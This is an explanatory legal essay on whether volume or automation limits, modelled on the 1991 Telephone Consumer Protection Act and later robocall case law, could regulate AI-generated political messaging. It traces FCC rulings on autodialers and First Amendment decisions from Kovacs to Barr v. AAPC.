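# Volume and automation as the legal line for permissible AI persuasion

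## What a volume or automation rule is, and the 1991 law that set the model

A volume or automation rule limits messages based on how many a sender sends or how much of the work a machine does, regardless of their content. Governments have mostly used such rules against unwanted telephone calls. The best-known example is the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts robocalls.

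Lawmakers can now apply this approach to artificial intelligence, because language models can write campaign messages and hold conversations with voters in text or in a synthetic voice. Those who want to permit some of these uses and forbid the rest could draw the line based on scale. Such a rule would let a volunteer draft a letter with a chatbot but forbid a system that contacts a million voters unattended.

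The TCPA is a useful test of how such a line holds up because callers, regulators and judges have argued over its wording for thirty-five years. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes and enforces rules under the Act, still receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about any other issue, according to a draft order it circulated in September 2026, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026).

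### Content, speaker and manner

A legislature can restrict political messages by their content, their speaker, or the manner of sending. A ban on false statements about the date of an election is a content rule. The US ban on election spending by foreign nationals is a speaker rule. Limits on loudspeaker trucks and recorded calls are manner rules, since they apply to any message from anyone.

A manner rule is attractive in politics because no official has to decide which political claims are true. An investigator can settle most cases from phone records and a look at the equipment. Congress relied on this advantage in 1991. The opening findings of its *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (1991) state that people regard automated or prerecorded calls as a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". The Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee's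 report on the bill, *Automated Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991), stressed that the restrictions applied equally to commercial, political and charitable calls.

The main objection to a pure manner rule is that it ignores what a message says. It treats a recorded call with the correct polling hours the same as one with false hours, and it doesn't stop a person from phoning voters one at a time and lying to them. A manner rule will therefore seem of little use to anyone who thinks deception is the central danger of AI in politics, but much more useful to someone who worries about one operator reaching everybody at almost no cost.

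### What automation does to the cost of a call

A telephone solicitor can make only a limited number of calls a day, and an employer has to pay for that time. *Telephone Advertising Consumer Rights Act* (1991), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on a parallel bill, put the average at 60 calls per solicitor per day. An automatic dialer playing a recorded message could make as many as 1,000 a day, "without incurring the normal cost of human intervention".

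Suppose a campaign wants to reach 100,000 households. A human caller earns $120 a day, and one person on the same pay can look after ten calling machines. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores line charges.

- Paid callers need 100,000 ÷ 60, or about 1,667 days of work. That costs $200,000, or $2 a call.
- Ten machines make 10,000 calls a day, so the job takes ten days and $1,200 in wages, or 1.2 cents a call.

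If a successful call is worth $20 to the campaign, paid callers cover their wages only if one call in ten succeeds. The machines break even at about one in 1,700, so the campaign can bother about 1,700 households for each one that responds. The cost of wages used to protect people from such campaigns, though no one had planned it that way.

The 1,000-call figure is a maximum, though, and few users seem to have come near it. The Senate committee cited data that more than 180,000 solicitors used these machines to call more than 7 million Americans a day, an average of about 39 people each. The House figure for solicitors in general was higher, at 60 calls. The gap between the machines' capacity and their actual use matters for drafting because Congress went on to define the forbidden equipment by its capacity.

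### Kinds of volume and steps of automation

Volume means the number of people one sender contacts, or the number of messages it sends, in a given period. A regulator can count messages per sender or per recipient. A per-sender count includes everything a campaign sends to everyone, which suits harms to the public at large, such as one operator flooding a local election with messages. A per-recipient count includes only what one sender sends to one person, which suits the harm of annoying that person.

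American telephone rules now contain many per-recipient limits. Under the FCC's current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Delivery restrictions*, a bank that relies on the exemption for fraud alerts may send a customer three messages per incident over three days. A clinic that relies on the health-care exemption may send a patient one message a day and three a week. Neither limit caps the total number of messages a sender may send, so a bank with ten million customers may text all of them. Per-recipient limits also don't cap how many messages or calls one person gets from all senders together. The House committee cited a telephone company study that projected an average of 36 sales calls a year for most Illinois households. A household would get that many if twelve firms each called it three times a year.

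Volume is also different from throughput, which is how much text or speech a persuader delivers to one person per unit of time within a conversation. A long exchange with a chatbot can have high throughput and still count as one contact.

Automation means that a machine does a step a person would otherwise do, and a messaging campaign has four such steps: choosing the recipients, dialing or sending, writing the message, and holding the conversation. By 1991 machines did the dialing and much of the choosing. The House committee estimated that computers assisted 82 percent of telemarketing businesses, and described software that picked out likely buyers from databases covering as many as 50 or 60 million people. People still wrote the scripts, and the machines could not hold a conversation. The Senate committee complained that they could not interact with a customer "except in preprogrammed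 ways".

These steps can easily be automated separately. One campaign might have software write 50,000 different texts and have volunteers press the send button for each. Another might have a person write one text and a machine send it to 50,000 phones. A rule about machine sending covers the second campaign but not the first, even if the first campaign's tailored texts persuade better.

Volume and automation can also occur separately. Five hundred volunteers dialing by hand at the House committee's average rate would make 30,000 calls a day with almost no automation, while a machine might make a single call. The TCPA is an automation rule, though Congress adopted it largely because of the volume of calls. Its basic prohibition applies to "any call" made by the forbidden means, even a single one.

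### Four tests for such a rule

A line based on volume or automation has to do several jobs at once, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Can the line be defined? A sender needs to know beforehand which side of it a system falls on, and a regulator needs to be able to check. The definition also has to survive new equipment.
2. Does it track the harm? A rule can catch harmless messages and miss harmful ones, and some of both is tolerable. The trouble starts when the count or the machine has little to do with what people object to.
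3. Is it cheap to evade? If a small redesign takes a system outside the rule while the recipients get the same messages in the same numbers, the rule has mostly bought a redesign.
4. Will courts allow it? In the United States this means the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than any other kind. It also means the ordinary business of judges reading a statute's words more narrowly than its enforcers would like.

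The tests conflict. Callers can learn from a precise definition where to stop or, if they want to evade the rule, how little they have to change. A vague or broad definition is harder to evade, but it also covers ordinary behavior and gives courts a reason to object.

### Why Congress acted in 1991

The Senate committee counted more than 40 states that had already passed laws against recorded calls or unsolicited telemarketing. These laws had limited effect because a state had no jurisdiction over calls from other states, and telemarketers could locate elsewhere. The FCC had looked at the matter in 1980 and 1986 and declined to act. Congress found that more than 300,000 solicitors were calling more than 18 million Americans a day, and concluded that a ban on automated or prerecorded calls to homes, with exceptions for consent and emergencies, was "the only effective means" of protection.

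Many of the complaints concerned what the machines did to a telephone line. Some dialed numbers in sequence, so they rang hospitals, fire stations and unlisted homes, and tied up every line of a business at once. Some held the line after the person had hung up, which was dangerous in an emergency. The machines also filled answering-machine tapes. The Senate committee added that a recording spares the caller from hearing how frustrated the person has become. Much of this describes 1991 hardware. A system that can converse can also accept a refusal and hang up, so a defender of the same legal line today would have to rest more of the case on cost and volume.

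The evidence that people objected to automation itself was weaker than the findings suggest. The House committee relied on a 1990 survey in which the Roper Organization asked 2,000 adults to rate 19 annoyances. Seventy percent found sales calls from a computer very annoying, only slightly more than the 67 percent who said the same of calls from people selling things. The committee itself traced subscribers' objections to the volume and unexpectedness of the calls, and calls from live callers can also be numerous and unexpected.

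### What the Act forbids

Congress wrote two separate triggers into the law, one for the dialing equipment and one for the voice.

The equipment trigger is the "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, defined as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. The definition was aimed at machines that make up numbers or run through them in order, like those that rang the hospitals. Software that selected likely buyers from a database was already common, but the definition doesn't plainly mention it. The wording remains unchanged in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. Regulators later read it broadly, but in 2021 the Supreme Court read it so narrowly that it excludes software that dials from targeted lists, as Shanor explained in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing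 the federal robocall ban*.

The voice trigger is "an artificial or prerecorded voice". It depends on what the recipient hears, however the caller dialed the number. An earlier House draft had no separate voice trigger. It defined an autodialer as a machine that generated numbers, dialed them and delivered a recorded message, so a machine that did only some of these things would not have been covered. Congress dropped the recorded message from the definition and joined the two triggers with an "or". That choice has been one of the most durable parts of the Act, because the voice trigger doesn't depend on how anyone defines a number generator.

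Neither trigger depends on who or what wrote the message. The FCC's proposed definition of "AI-generated call," published in the Federal Register in 2024, included machine-written text, but the agency acknowledged that its proposed duties for such texts would apply only if the sender used an autodialer. It also pointed out that the TCPA's ban on artificial voices covers only calls that a caller makes or initiates. The ban therefore doesn't apply when a voter calls a campaign's AI line.

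### Cellphones and home telephones

The law restricts calls to cellphones more than calls to home lines. Without the recipient's consent, a caller may not use an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice to call a cellphone, pager, emergency line, hospital room or any number whose owner pays for incoming calls. For ordinary home lines, this part of the law requires consent only for an artificial or prerecorded voice, so a live person may use an autodialer without consent.

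The law was stricter for cellular phones because cellular customers in 1991 paid for each incoming call. The FCC applied this rule strictly. In its first set of rules, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (1992), it considered a market research firm whose program dialed cellular numbers, usually in the middle of the night, to estimate each carrier's market share. The program let a phone ring twice and disconnected if anyone answered, which by the firm's account happened three times in a thousand calls. The calls carried no message and sold nothing, but the FCC ruled that the firm needed consent because the few subscribers who answered would have to pay. As people gave up their landlines, the stricter cellular rule came to govern most calls, long after most customers had stopped paying per call.

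### Consent and damages

Consent makes almost any of these calls lawful. The Act's phrase is "prior express consent", and the Senate committee deliberately removed a requirement that it be in writing. The FCC went further in 1992 and decided that people who knowingly give out their phone number have in effect agreed to be called there, unless they say otherwise. A group called Private Citizen had urged the FCC not to do this. It won a narrower point, that a business has no consent to robocall a number it merely captured through caller ID without notice. The FCC now requires written consent for most advertising calls, but oral consent is still enough for political calls.

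A recipient can sue for actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the award if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. Ten thousand recorded calls to cellphones without consent therefore carry a potential liability of $5 million, or $15 million if willful. In the calculation above, those calls cost $120 in wages. But the deterrent effect depends on how many recipients sue. The machine saves about $1.99 a call over a paid caller, so at these invented wages, robocalling stays cheaper than hiring people if fewer than about one recipient in 250 collects $500. State attorneys general can also sue, and the FCC can impose its own penalties.

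### Which political calls the law reaches

Congress let the FCC exempt calls to homes "not made for a commercial purpose", and the FCC did so in 1992. It reasoned that commercial calls had produced by far the most complaints, and that nobody had shown noncommercial calls to be as serious a concern. The exemption covered recorded calls from nonprofit groups and for political polling. It was based on the telephone traffic of the time, and it brought content back into a law that its sponsors had praised for ignoring content. Since 1992 a recorded sales pitch to a home has needed consent (or, for many years, an existing business relationship), while a recorded campaign message has not. Congress did not give the FCC a similar general power to exempt noncommercial calls to cellphones.

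The present position, as set out in a consumer guide, the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, and in the current regulations, is this:

| Political call or text | To a cellphone | To a home landline |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded or artificial voice, including an AI-generated voice | Needs prior consent | No consent needed for up to three calls in 30 days |
| Live caller, autodialed | Needs prior consent | No consent needed |
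| Live caller, dialed by hand | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| Text sent with an autodialer | Needs prior consent | Does not arise |
| Text sent manually | No consent needed | Does not arise |

Campaigns are also exempt from the National Do Not Call Registry, the list people join to avoid sales calls. The Act's rules on "telephone solicitation" cover only attempts to sell property, goods or services, and they exclude tax-exempt nonprofits.

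The House committee explained that omission partly by saying that unwanted political and charitable calls were fewer and that people were more likely to expect them. It was also concerned about the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court had treated the speech of charitable and political organizations as "core" protected speech. The committee asked the FCC to consider whether such calls needed tighter limits, and in 1992 the FCC decided not to seek authority to impose them. The Senate committee considered the same free-speech problem but thought Congress could restrict recorded political calls to homes as readily as recorded sales calls, so long as the law regulated the use of the machine and not the content of the message.

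## Whether free-speech law allows limits on automated political messages, 1949 to 2020

The Senate committee's distinction between the machine and the message comes from First Amendment law. Courts call a rule content-neutral if it regulates the manner of speech, and content-based if it depends on the topic or message. A ban that covers only campaign loudspeakers is content-based, even though it treats all parties alike.

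Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules, which must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest and leave speakers ample other ways to get the message out. They apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, which they presume unconstitutional unless the government proves that the rules are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under strict scrutiny, the legislature must use a less restrictive rule if one would work as well. Laws often survive intermediate scrutiny but seldom survive strict scrutiny.

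In *Victory Processing, LLC v. Fox* (2019), a case about Montana's robocall law, the Ninth Circuit explained that a law can be content-based in two ways. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for nine western states, one level below the Supreme Court.) First, the law's wording may single out a topic or purpose. Such a law faces strict scrutiny even if the government's motive was innocent, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a town's sign rules. Second, the wording may be neutral, but the government can't justify the law without referring to what the speech communicates. The second way matters for AI because much of the worry about AI in politics concerns how the messages affect voters' opinions.

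### Sound trucks and campaign money

The earliest relevant case, *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), concerned sound volume. Trenton, New Jersey, had an ordinance against vehicles that broadcast "loud and raucous noises" on its streets. A man convicted under it argued that it violated his freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by a close vote. In the law review note *Sound Amplifiers Reconsidered*, Benson and Resnick (1949) counted four dissents and five separate opinions, none of which had a majority.

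The main attraction of a sound truck is that it reaches many people for little money. According to the lead opinion in *Kovacs*, this was not enough to earn constitutional protection for something officials reasonably consider a nuisance "when easy means of publicity are open". Robocallers later made much the same argument about cost, and courts answered by citing this passage.

Campaign finance law weighs against limits on the quantity of political speech. In the 1970s Congress capped both what people could give to campaigns and what campaigns and others could spend. Some defenders of the caps compared them to the Trenton ordinance, arguing that if a city can limit how loud a sound truck is, Congress can limit the amount of money in campaigns. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected the comparison. It upheld the limits on contributions but struck down those on spending.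 The Court reasoned that the Trenton rule limited how a truck operated, not how much anyone could use it. It called caps on money "direct quantity restrictions" on political communication, because less money means fewer issues discussed, in less depth, before a smaller audience.

*Buckley* is a serious problem for a rule that caps a campaign's total messages. A state limit of 50,000 texts per campaign would restrict the size of the audience as directly as any spending ceiling, and it would apply even to texts sent to people who want them. A per-recipient limit, such as three texts a month to any one voter, is easier to defend. Like the decibel rule, it limits what one listener has to put up with and still lets the sender reach everyone.

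A ban on automated sending is harder to classify because it sets no ceiling on the number of messages but can shrink an audience drastically. At the hypothetical wages used earlier, $1,200 pays for 100,000 recorded calls but only 600 calls by paid callers. Courts have nevertheless treated robocall bans as limits on the manner of speech, mainly because a ban closes one channel and leaves the others open, while the *Buckley* ceilings applied to almost every channel at once. The robocall cases didn't test a numerical cap, because the laws restricted a method.

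### Two neutral rules upheld in 1995

Before the TCPA took effect, the National Association of Telecomputer Operators, a group of automated callers, challenged the law's ban on recorded calls to homes. It estimated that only 3 percent of solicitation calls were recorded, though the FCC's figure for telemarketing calls was 17 to 30 percent. The group argued that banning so few calls would do little for privacy while live sales calls continued. A trial judge in Oregon agreed and declared the ban unconstitutional.

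In *Moser v. Federal Communications Commission* (1995), the Ninth Circuit reversed the lower court and upheld the limits on automated telemarketing calls. It gave weight to Congress's findings that automated calls were especially intrusive, and held that Congress "may reduce the volume of intrusive telemarketing calls without completely eliminating the calls". Callers could still hire live solicitors, or play a recording to anyone who had agreed to hear it or had first spoken to a live person. The court quoted *Kovacs* in response to companies that preferred machines because they were cheap.

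The ruling did not cover the FCC's 1992 exemption for noncommercial calls to homes because the callers had challenged only the statute. The court treated the statute as neutral because it allowed but did not require the FCC to create such an exemption.

Richard Van Bergen, who ran for governor of Minnesota in 1994, brought the other 1995 challenge. The state's robocall law had applied only to sales calls, because the state supreme court had read it that way in 1992. In 1994 the legislature extended it to "any call, regardless of its content". Van Bergen planned to reach voters cheaply with recorded calls that described his campaign and gave a toll-free number for more information. He sued after the attorney general's staff told him they would enforce the law against such calls. He lost at trial and, after the primary, lost again in the Eighth Circuit in *Van Bergen v. Minnesota* (1995).

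The judges first had to decide whether the law was neutral, since it exempted some callers. Schools could send recordings to parents, employers could announce work schedules, and anyone could call people with whom they had a current business or personal relationship. The court read these exceptions as cases of implied consent. The exceptions depended on the relationship between the caller and the person called, and a stranger needed permission whatever the message was about.

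The court then reasoned that recorded calls were worse than other intrusions because a recording can't respond to a refusal. A householder can put up a sign to keep canvassers away and can tell a live caller not to call again, but may have to answer the same unwanted recorded caller repeatedly. The judges added that the large number of telemarketing calls strengthened the state's case.

Van Bergen replied that hiring live operators to introduce his recordings would cost too much. The court thought the extra cost would be small, because an operator could get consent, leave the machine to play the message and move on to the next call. It also listed mail, leaflets, posters and volunteers as alternatives. The court may have underestimated the cost of operators, who would still have to wait for each person to answer and would lose time on every refusal. But intermediate scrutiny doesn't entitle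 a speaker to the cheapest channel, and the court found the alternatives ample.

### State laws that singled out political calls

South Carolina's 1991 law, by contrast, banned recorded calls made without consent or an existing relationship only if they sold something or were "of a political nature". *Selective anti-robocall statute violates First Amendment*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, listed some of the calls that remained legal: genuine opinion surveys, religious messages, and ideological messages that did not count as political.

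The law led to the arrest of Robert Cahaly, a Republican consultant. According to the charges, he sent a recorded "one-question survey" to voters in six state house districts in September 2010. It asked whether the local Democrat should invite Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, to come and campaign, and told listeners to press 1 or 2. The day before the calls, the state attorney general's office had issued a letter saying that automated political polls were legal as long as they didn't advocate a candidate. Democratic candidates in all six districts complained. A magistrate issued six arrest warrants on the eve of the election, the state police announced them on election day, and Cahaly turned himself in the day after. The charges were dismissed eighteen months later.

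Cahaly then won his challenge to the law in the Fourth Circuit's *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015), decided shortly after *Reed*. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out political and consumer calls. It assumed that protecting people's peace at home was a compelling interest, but found that the state had not shown that milder measures, such as limiting calling hours, requiring callers to identify themselves, or using do-not-call lists, would fail. It also found that the law covered too much, since Congress had determined that commercial calls were a far bigger problem than political ones, and too little, since it allowed unlimited recorded calls on every other subject.

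Cahaly got no damages because the court held that the police had probable cause. An officer could reasonably have thought the survey was a sham because one witness said that pressing a button was not an option. The case shows a practical problem with a topic-based rule. Someone has to decide whether a loaded poll question is political advocacy, and here officials reached different answers within weeks of each other. A rule covering every recorded call would not have required that decision.

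A 1991 Montana law likewise banned recorded calls for five purposes, including promoting a political campaign, unless a live operator first obtained permission. Victory Processing, a Michigan firm that ran polls and political calls, stayed out of the state on its lawyers' advice and sued. The trial judge upheld the law even under strict scrutiny, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in 2019.

The appeals judges accepted that privacy was a compelling interest and that it extended to cellphones. But they said the harms Montana had described, blocked lines and full answering machines, didn't depend on the subject of the call. They saw no reason to think that an automated fundraising call from a campaign was more intrusive than one from a nonpolitical charity. Montana insisted that the law targeted the method of delivery, but the court answered that, if so, it left too many calls unregulated. In a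 footnote, the judges added that their analysis might be different if Montana had required a live operator for every recorded call, as California did under a law they had upheld in 1996.

The National Law Review's *First Amendment Morass* (2019) found it ironic that the court struck down Montana's law after upholding the far broader TCPA. The result is ironic, but it follows from the doctrine. Montana restricted less speech than a general ban would have, but it lost because of how it chose which speech to restrict.

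### Indiana's general rule

Indiana's law required consent or a live operator for automatically dialed calls that played recorded messages, with the same three exceptions as Minnesota's. Patriotic Veterans, a nonprofit advocacy group, argued that such a law was unconstitutional after *Reed* and that the First Amendment required an exemption for political speech. The Seventh Circuit rejected both arguments in *Patriotic Veterans, Inc. v. Zoeller* (2017).

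Judge Easterbrook assumed that the group couldn't afford live operators and that the law therefore banned, in practice, its calls to anyone who hadn't agreed beforehand. He still found the law valid, because its exceptions concerned "who may be called, not what may be said". The exception for work schedules did depend partly on the message, but the group had no complaint about calls to its own employees. The exemption the group wanted for political calls "would be real content discrimination", he wrote, and would make it unconstitutional to keep banning recorded advertisements.

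The Seventh Circuit's explanation of the harm depended less on old telephone hardware than the Eighth Circuit's had. The court reasoned that every call takes some of the recipient's time and attention, and that calls without a live person are frustrating to receive but cheap to place, so people receive more of them. This reasoning would still apply to a machine that could hold a conversation.

In its petition to the Supreme Court, Patriotic Veterans (2017) described automated calling as a means of "prompt, effective, and consistent delivery" of its views on candidates and officeholders, and objected that Indiana had made this speech a crime because some people might find it annoying. The argument has some merit, since a recording gives every listener the same words, which a roomful of volunteers won't do, and a small group may have no other affordable way to reach a whole state in the last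 days of a campaign. The Court declined to hear the case on June 26, 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Patriotic Veterans, Inc. v. Hill*, 2017).

### The consultants' case against the cellphone ban

In 2015 Congress gave political callers a better argument when it amended the TCPA's ban on robocalls to cellphones to allow any call "made solely to collect a debt owed to or guaranteed by the United States". The exception covered many student loans and mortgages. The American Association of Political Consultants and three other organizations, which wanted to use robocalls to discuss candidates, raise money, run polls and get out the vote, sued. They argued that Congress had favored debt collectors' speech over theirs, and they asked the courts to strike down the entire cellphone ban rather than just the exception.

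The trial court agreed that the law was now content-based but upheld it, finding that the government had a compelling interest in collecting its debts. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit held the debt exception unconstitutional, removed it and left the ban in place. The government appealed to save the exception, and the consultants supported the appeal in the hope of bringing down the ban.

The Supreme Court affirmed the Fourth Circuit in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Justice Kavanaugh wrote in the lead opinion that the law allowed recorded calls asking people to pay a government debt but not ones asking them to donate to a campaign, which was "about as content-based as it gets". The government suggested that the exception for debt calls depended on who was calling or on the economic activity involved, but Kavanaugh answered that it depended on the subject of the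 call. The government conceded that the exception couldn't survive strict scrutiny.

Six justices found the exception unconstitutional, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito applied *Reed*. Justice Sotomayor thought the exception failed even intermediate scrutiny. Justice Gorsuch applied strict scrutiny on separate grounds, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Barr v. AAPC and Content-Based Discrimination* pointed out that he neither agreed with *Reed* nor cited it. Justices Breyer, Ginsburg and Kagan would have upheld the exception.

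The remedy mattered more to the callers, because seven justices voted to cut out the exception and keep the ban. The Communications Act, which includes the TCPA, has since 1934 required courts to keep the rest of the Act if one provision is struck down, and the robocall ban could plainly work without an exception that Congress had added twenty-four years later. Gorsuch, joined on this by Thomas, objected that the remedy silenced more people and helped nobody who had sued. He would have barred the government from enforcing the ban against the consultants.

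Shanor, in *Fractured court rules in favor of political consultants in First Amendment challenge*, wrote that the consultants won the constitutional argument without getting the result they wanted. *First Amendment News 262*, a newsletter from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, called it ironic that the Supreme Court had enlarged a ban on speech while enforcing the First Amendment. The Eighth Circuit had taken a similar approach in 2017, when Victor Gresham, a caller, challenged Minnesota's robocall law. The state had by then added an exception for charities collecting clothing for disabled veterans, and the Eighth Circuit held that the exception could be removed and the rest of the law left in place.

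In *Barr*, the Supreme Court did not rule on the separate restriction on calls to home telephones or on the FCC's own exemptions, because the consultants had not challenged either. The FCC's lighter treatment of noncommercial calls to homes therefore remained in place at the end of 2020.

### What this means for a rule on AI in politics

A law about AI-generated political messages would, like Montana's law, regulate speech by topic and so have to survive strict scrutiny. The state would need evidence that automated political messages do harm that automated advertising and fundraising do not, and that requiring senders to identify themselves or honor opt-outs would be inadequate. Neither Montana nor South Carolina produced such evidence for recorded calls.

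To get the easier test, the legislature would have to require consent for automated messages on every subject, including appointment reminders and delivery notices. Such a law would lead to requests for exemptions. Appeals courts have upheld exemptions based on a relationship, such as one for a school calling parents. Exemptions based on subject, including the kind for political speech that came up again in 2026, endanger the law's neutrality.

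The *Barr* remedy also works only where there is a general ban. When the Court struck down the debt exception, the 1991 ban remained. By contrast, a successful challenge to a free-standing statute on AI political messages would leave those messages unregulated, as happened with the political clause of Montana's law.

### When the machine writes the message

In the cases from 1995 to 2020, a machine dialed a number and played a recording of a message that a person had chosen. Whether the law allows limits on political messages composed by software is a different question, and the robocall precedents can support either answer.

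The best argument that they carry over is that a limit on AI-written messages could apply regardless of content and have a familiar justification. Suppose a law required consent before anyone sent unsolicited AI-written messages in bulk, on any subject. An investigator would ask how the sender produced the text and whether the recipient had agreed. The meaning of the message would be irrelevant, and a campaign could send the identical words if a person had written them. Writing takes time, which has limited how many different messages a campaign can address to individual voters. Software removes that limit, and the messages take up recipients' attention, as the Seventh Circuit described. A court could cite *Kovacs* to reject the complaint that human writers cost more.

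The robocall laws restricted how a message was delivered, not its wording. Van Bergen could have had volunteers read out his script, and voters would have heard the same thing. A restriction on machine writing, however, affects what gets said. A campaign with two employees can use software to answer a thousand voters' separate questions about a tax plan, and most of those answers would not be written without it. In *Buckley*, the justices listed the number of issues discussed and the depth of the discussion among the things that a quantity limit reduces, and a limit on machine writing would reduce both.

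Opponents can also question whether authorship has anything to do with the harm. A phone buzzes the same way whether a volunteer or a language model wrote the text, just as Montana's two fundraising calls tied up the line in the same way. If the state is worried about interruption, it could regulate bulk sending regardless of who wrote the messages. If it answers that AI-written text is more persuasive or more misleading, it is justifying the rule by what the messages communicate. The rule would then be content-based in the less obvious of the two ways the Ninth Circuit described, even if its wording were neutral. I think this is the hardest objection for defenders of an authorship rule to answer.

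Another argument is that voters have a free-speech right to read what software writes, even if the software has no such rights itself. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign mail it classed as communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, so it didn't matter whether the foreign sender had any. On this view, a state that blocks AI-written answers takes information away from citizens.

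Van Bergen claimed a right to receive calls, but the Eighth Circuit rejected this claim in one sentence because he had not shown that the state's limit on the hours of live sales calls had kept any information from him. The claim therefore remains largely untested for automated messages.

The right to receive a message belongs to people who want it, but the same body of law also protects people who don't. The Eighth Circuit cited a 1970 decision that let householders order a mailer to stop sending them anything. Consent rules respect both wishes in principle, but in practice they block messages by default, and few people will sign up in advance for political messages they haven't seen. Such a default can be unconstitutional when the government picks out the mail by its content, as in *Lamont*, but it can be valid when it covers every subject, as in the Indiana case. A voter who opens a chat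 window and asks a question has a much stronger claim to receive the answer, because the voter has clearly consented and isn't being interrupted.

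## How regulators widened the definition of an autodialer, 2003 to 2018

Courts that upheld robocall laws seldom had to decide what a robocall was, because a recording is easy to recognize. The TCPA's restriction on live calls and texts to cellphones was harder to apply because it depends on whether the sender used an autodialer, which the recipient usually can't tell. Between 2003 and 2015, the FCC read the definition of an autodialer more and more broadly to keep up with the industry. A federal appeals court later ruled that the agency had gone too far.

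### From random numbers to lists

A machine that dials made-up telephone numbers wastes many calls on disconnected lines and people who would never buy the product. A good list avoids much of that waste. By 2003 the telemarketing industry was telling the FCC that calling from lists was far more cost-effective, and the agency agreed that the industry had moved away from dialing arbitrary numbers.

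The statute's definition of an autodialer still depended on a "random or sequential number generator", which a dialer that reads numbers from a purchased list doesn't need. The FCC's early reading was narrow. In 1992 it said that speed dialing fell outside the ban because a speed dialer doesn't generate numbers at random or in sequence. According to a footnote in its 2008 ruling, it also said that debt collectors' calls were "not autodialer calls" for the same reason.

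### How a predictive dialer works

The machine that caused most of the trouble was the predictive dialer, which call centers use to keep their agents talking. It works in this way:

1. The firm loads a list of numbers.
2. The software estimates how long people take to answer and when each agent will finish the current call.
3. It dials several numbers for each agent who is about to come free, while the agents are still talking to other people.
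4. When someone answers, it connects that person to a free agent. Some systems first listen for an answering machine, which causes a pause.
5. If no agent is free, it hangs up or leaves the person listening to silence, which the industry calls "dead air".

Suppose ten agents come free each minute and people answer one call in four. If the dialer places 40 calls a minute, it can expect ten answers, but the number varies by chance. In about four minutes out of ten, more than ten people will answer, and at least one of them will hear silence. If it places only 30 calls, that happens in about one minute out of ten, but on average two or three agents sit idle. (This invented example treats each minute separately.) The firm chooses the trade-off by setting the share of calls it is willing to abandon.

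People told the FCC they were getting three to ten hang-up calls a day. The National Consumers League compared the practice to having three salespeople knock on all twenty doors of a street at once. The FCC (2003) pointed out that because the dialer had already hung up, people often had no chance to ask the company to stop calling.

Predictive dialing doesn't depend on where the numbers come from. The FCC described the main feature of predictive software as "a timing function, not number storage or generation". According to the Direct Marketing Association, only some dialers could be programmed to dial randomly or in sequence. The 1991 definition therefore seemed to cover some predictive dialers and miss others that would annoy people in the same way.

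A regulator could restrict abandoned calls directly. Oklahoma already banned dialers that abandoned more than 5 percent of answered calls in a day's campaign, and the FCC adopted its own restrictions on abandoned calls in 2003. Such a rule limits something people object to, and an investigator can check compliance from call records. But it does not limit a campaign that calls a million people and has an agent ready for each.

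### The 2003 order

Banks and card companies argued that predictive dialers were not autodialers because they didn't dial "randomly or sequentially". Consumer groups replied that the difference didn't matter to the person being called. One commenter, Wayne Strang, suggested asking Congress to change the definition to cover every device that can dial automatically. The FCC instead decided that the existing definition covered predictive dialers.

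The FCC relied partly on the word "capacity". Dialing hardware, when paired with certain software, could dial at random, in order or from a database, and the statutory definition depends only on what equipment has the capacity to do. The FCC also quoted Senator Hollings, the bill's chief Senate sponsor, as saying that the agency would have flexibility to deal with future technologies. Its best argument was that exempting machines with a list attached would let callers evade the law, since they could lawfully autodial hospitals, emergency lines and cellphones just by attaching a list.

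In what became the order's most important sentence, the FCC also explained that the equipment's basic function, "the capacity to dial numbers without human intervention", had not changed. The human intervention test comes from the phrase "without human intervention", which does not appear in the statutory definition. The statute describes how a machine gets its numbers, while the FCC's phrase describes how it dials them, and a machine can do either without the other.

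The order left callers unsure which of two theories the FCC had adopted. An industry petition, *CI TCPA Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2012), pointed out that the FCC might have meant only that a dialer with an unused number generator was still an autodialer, or it might have dropped the statute's generator requirement altogether. A firm that bought a dialer with no generator would be safe under the first theory and liable under the second.

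### The 2008 and 2012 reaffirmations

ACA International, a trade group for debt collectors with about 5,800 members, asked the FCC to reconsider its 2003 ruling. It argued that its members' predictive dialers did not generate phone numbers, because members dialed customers from lists. In 2008 the FCC said that the group had raised "no new information" and reaffirmed the 2003 position.

The FCC kept its definition of an autodialer broad but made it easier for debt collectors to show consent. It ruled that a customer who gives a creditor a cellphone number in the transaction that leads to a debt has consented to autodialed calls about that debt, though the creditor had to prove consent. A political campaign could apply the same reasoning to supporters who had given it their numbers, but not to strangers on a purchased voter list.

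In 2012, according to a legal alert on JD Supra, the agency described a covered dialer as one able to generate numbers and call them "without human intervention", whether the numbers actually came from a generator or a calling list. This wording tends to support the view that a dialer with a number generator was covered even if the generator went unused, but it didn't settle whether a machine without one was covered.

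### What "capacity" meant in 2015

By then much more money depended on the definition of an autodialer. According to the FCC, American wireless connections grew from about 140 million in 2002 to 326 million in 2012, so the strict cellphone rule applied to far more calls. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai* (2015) reports that TCPA lawsuits rose from 14 in 2008 to 1,908 in the first nine months of 2014. Pai was then one of the FCC's five commissioners and became its chairman in 2017.

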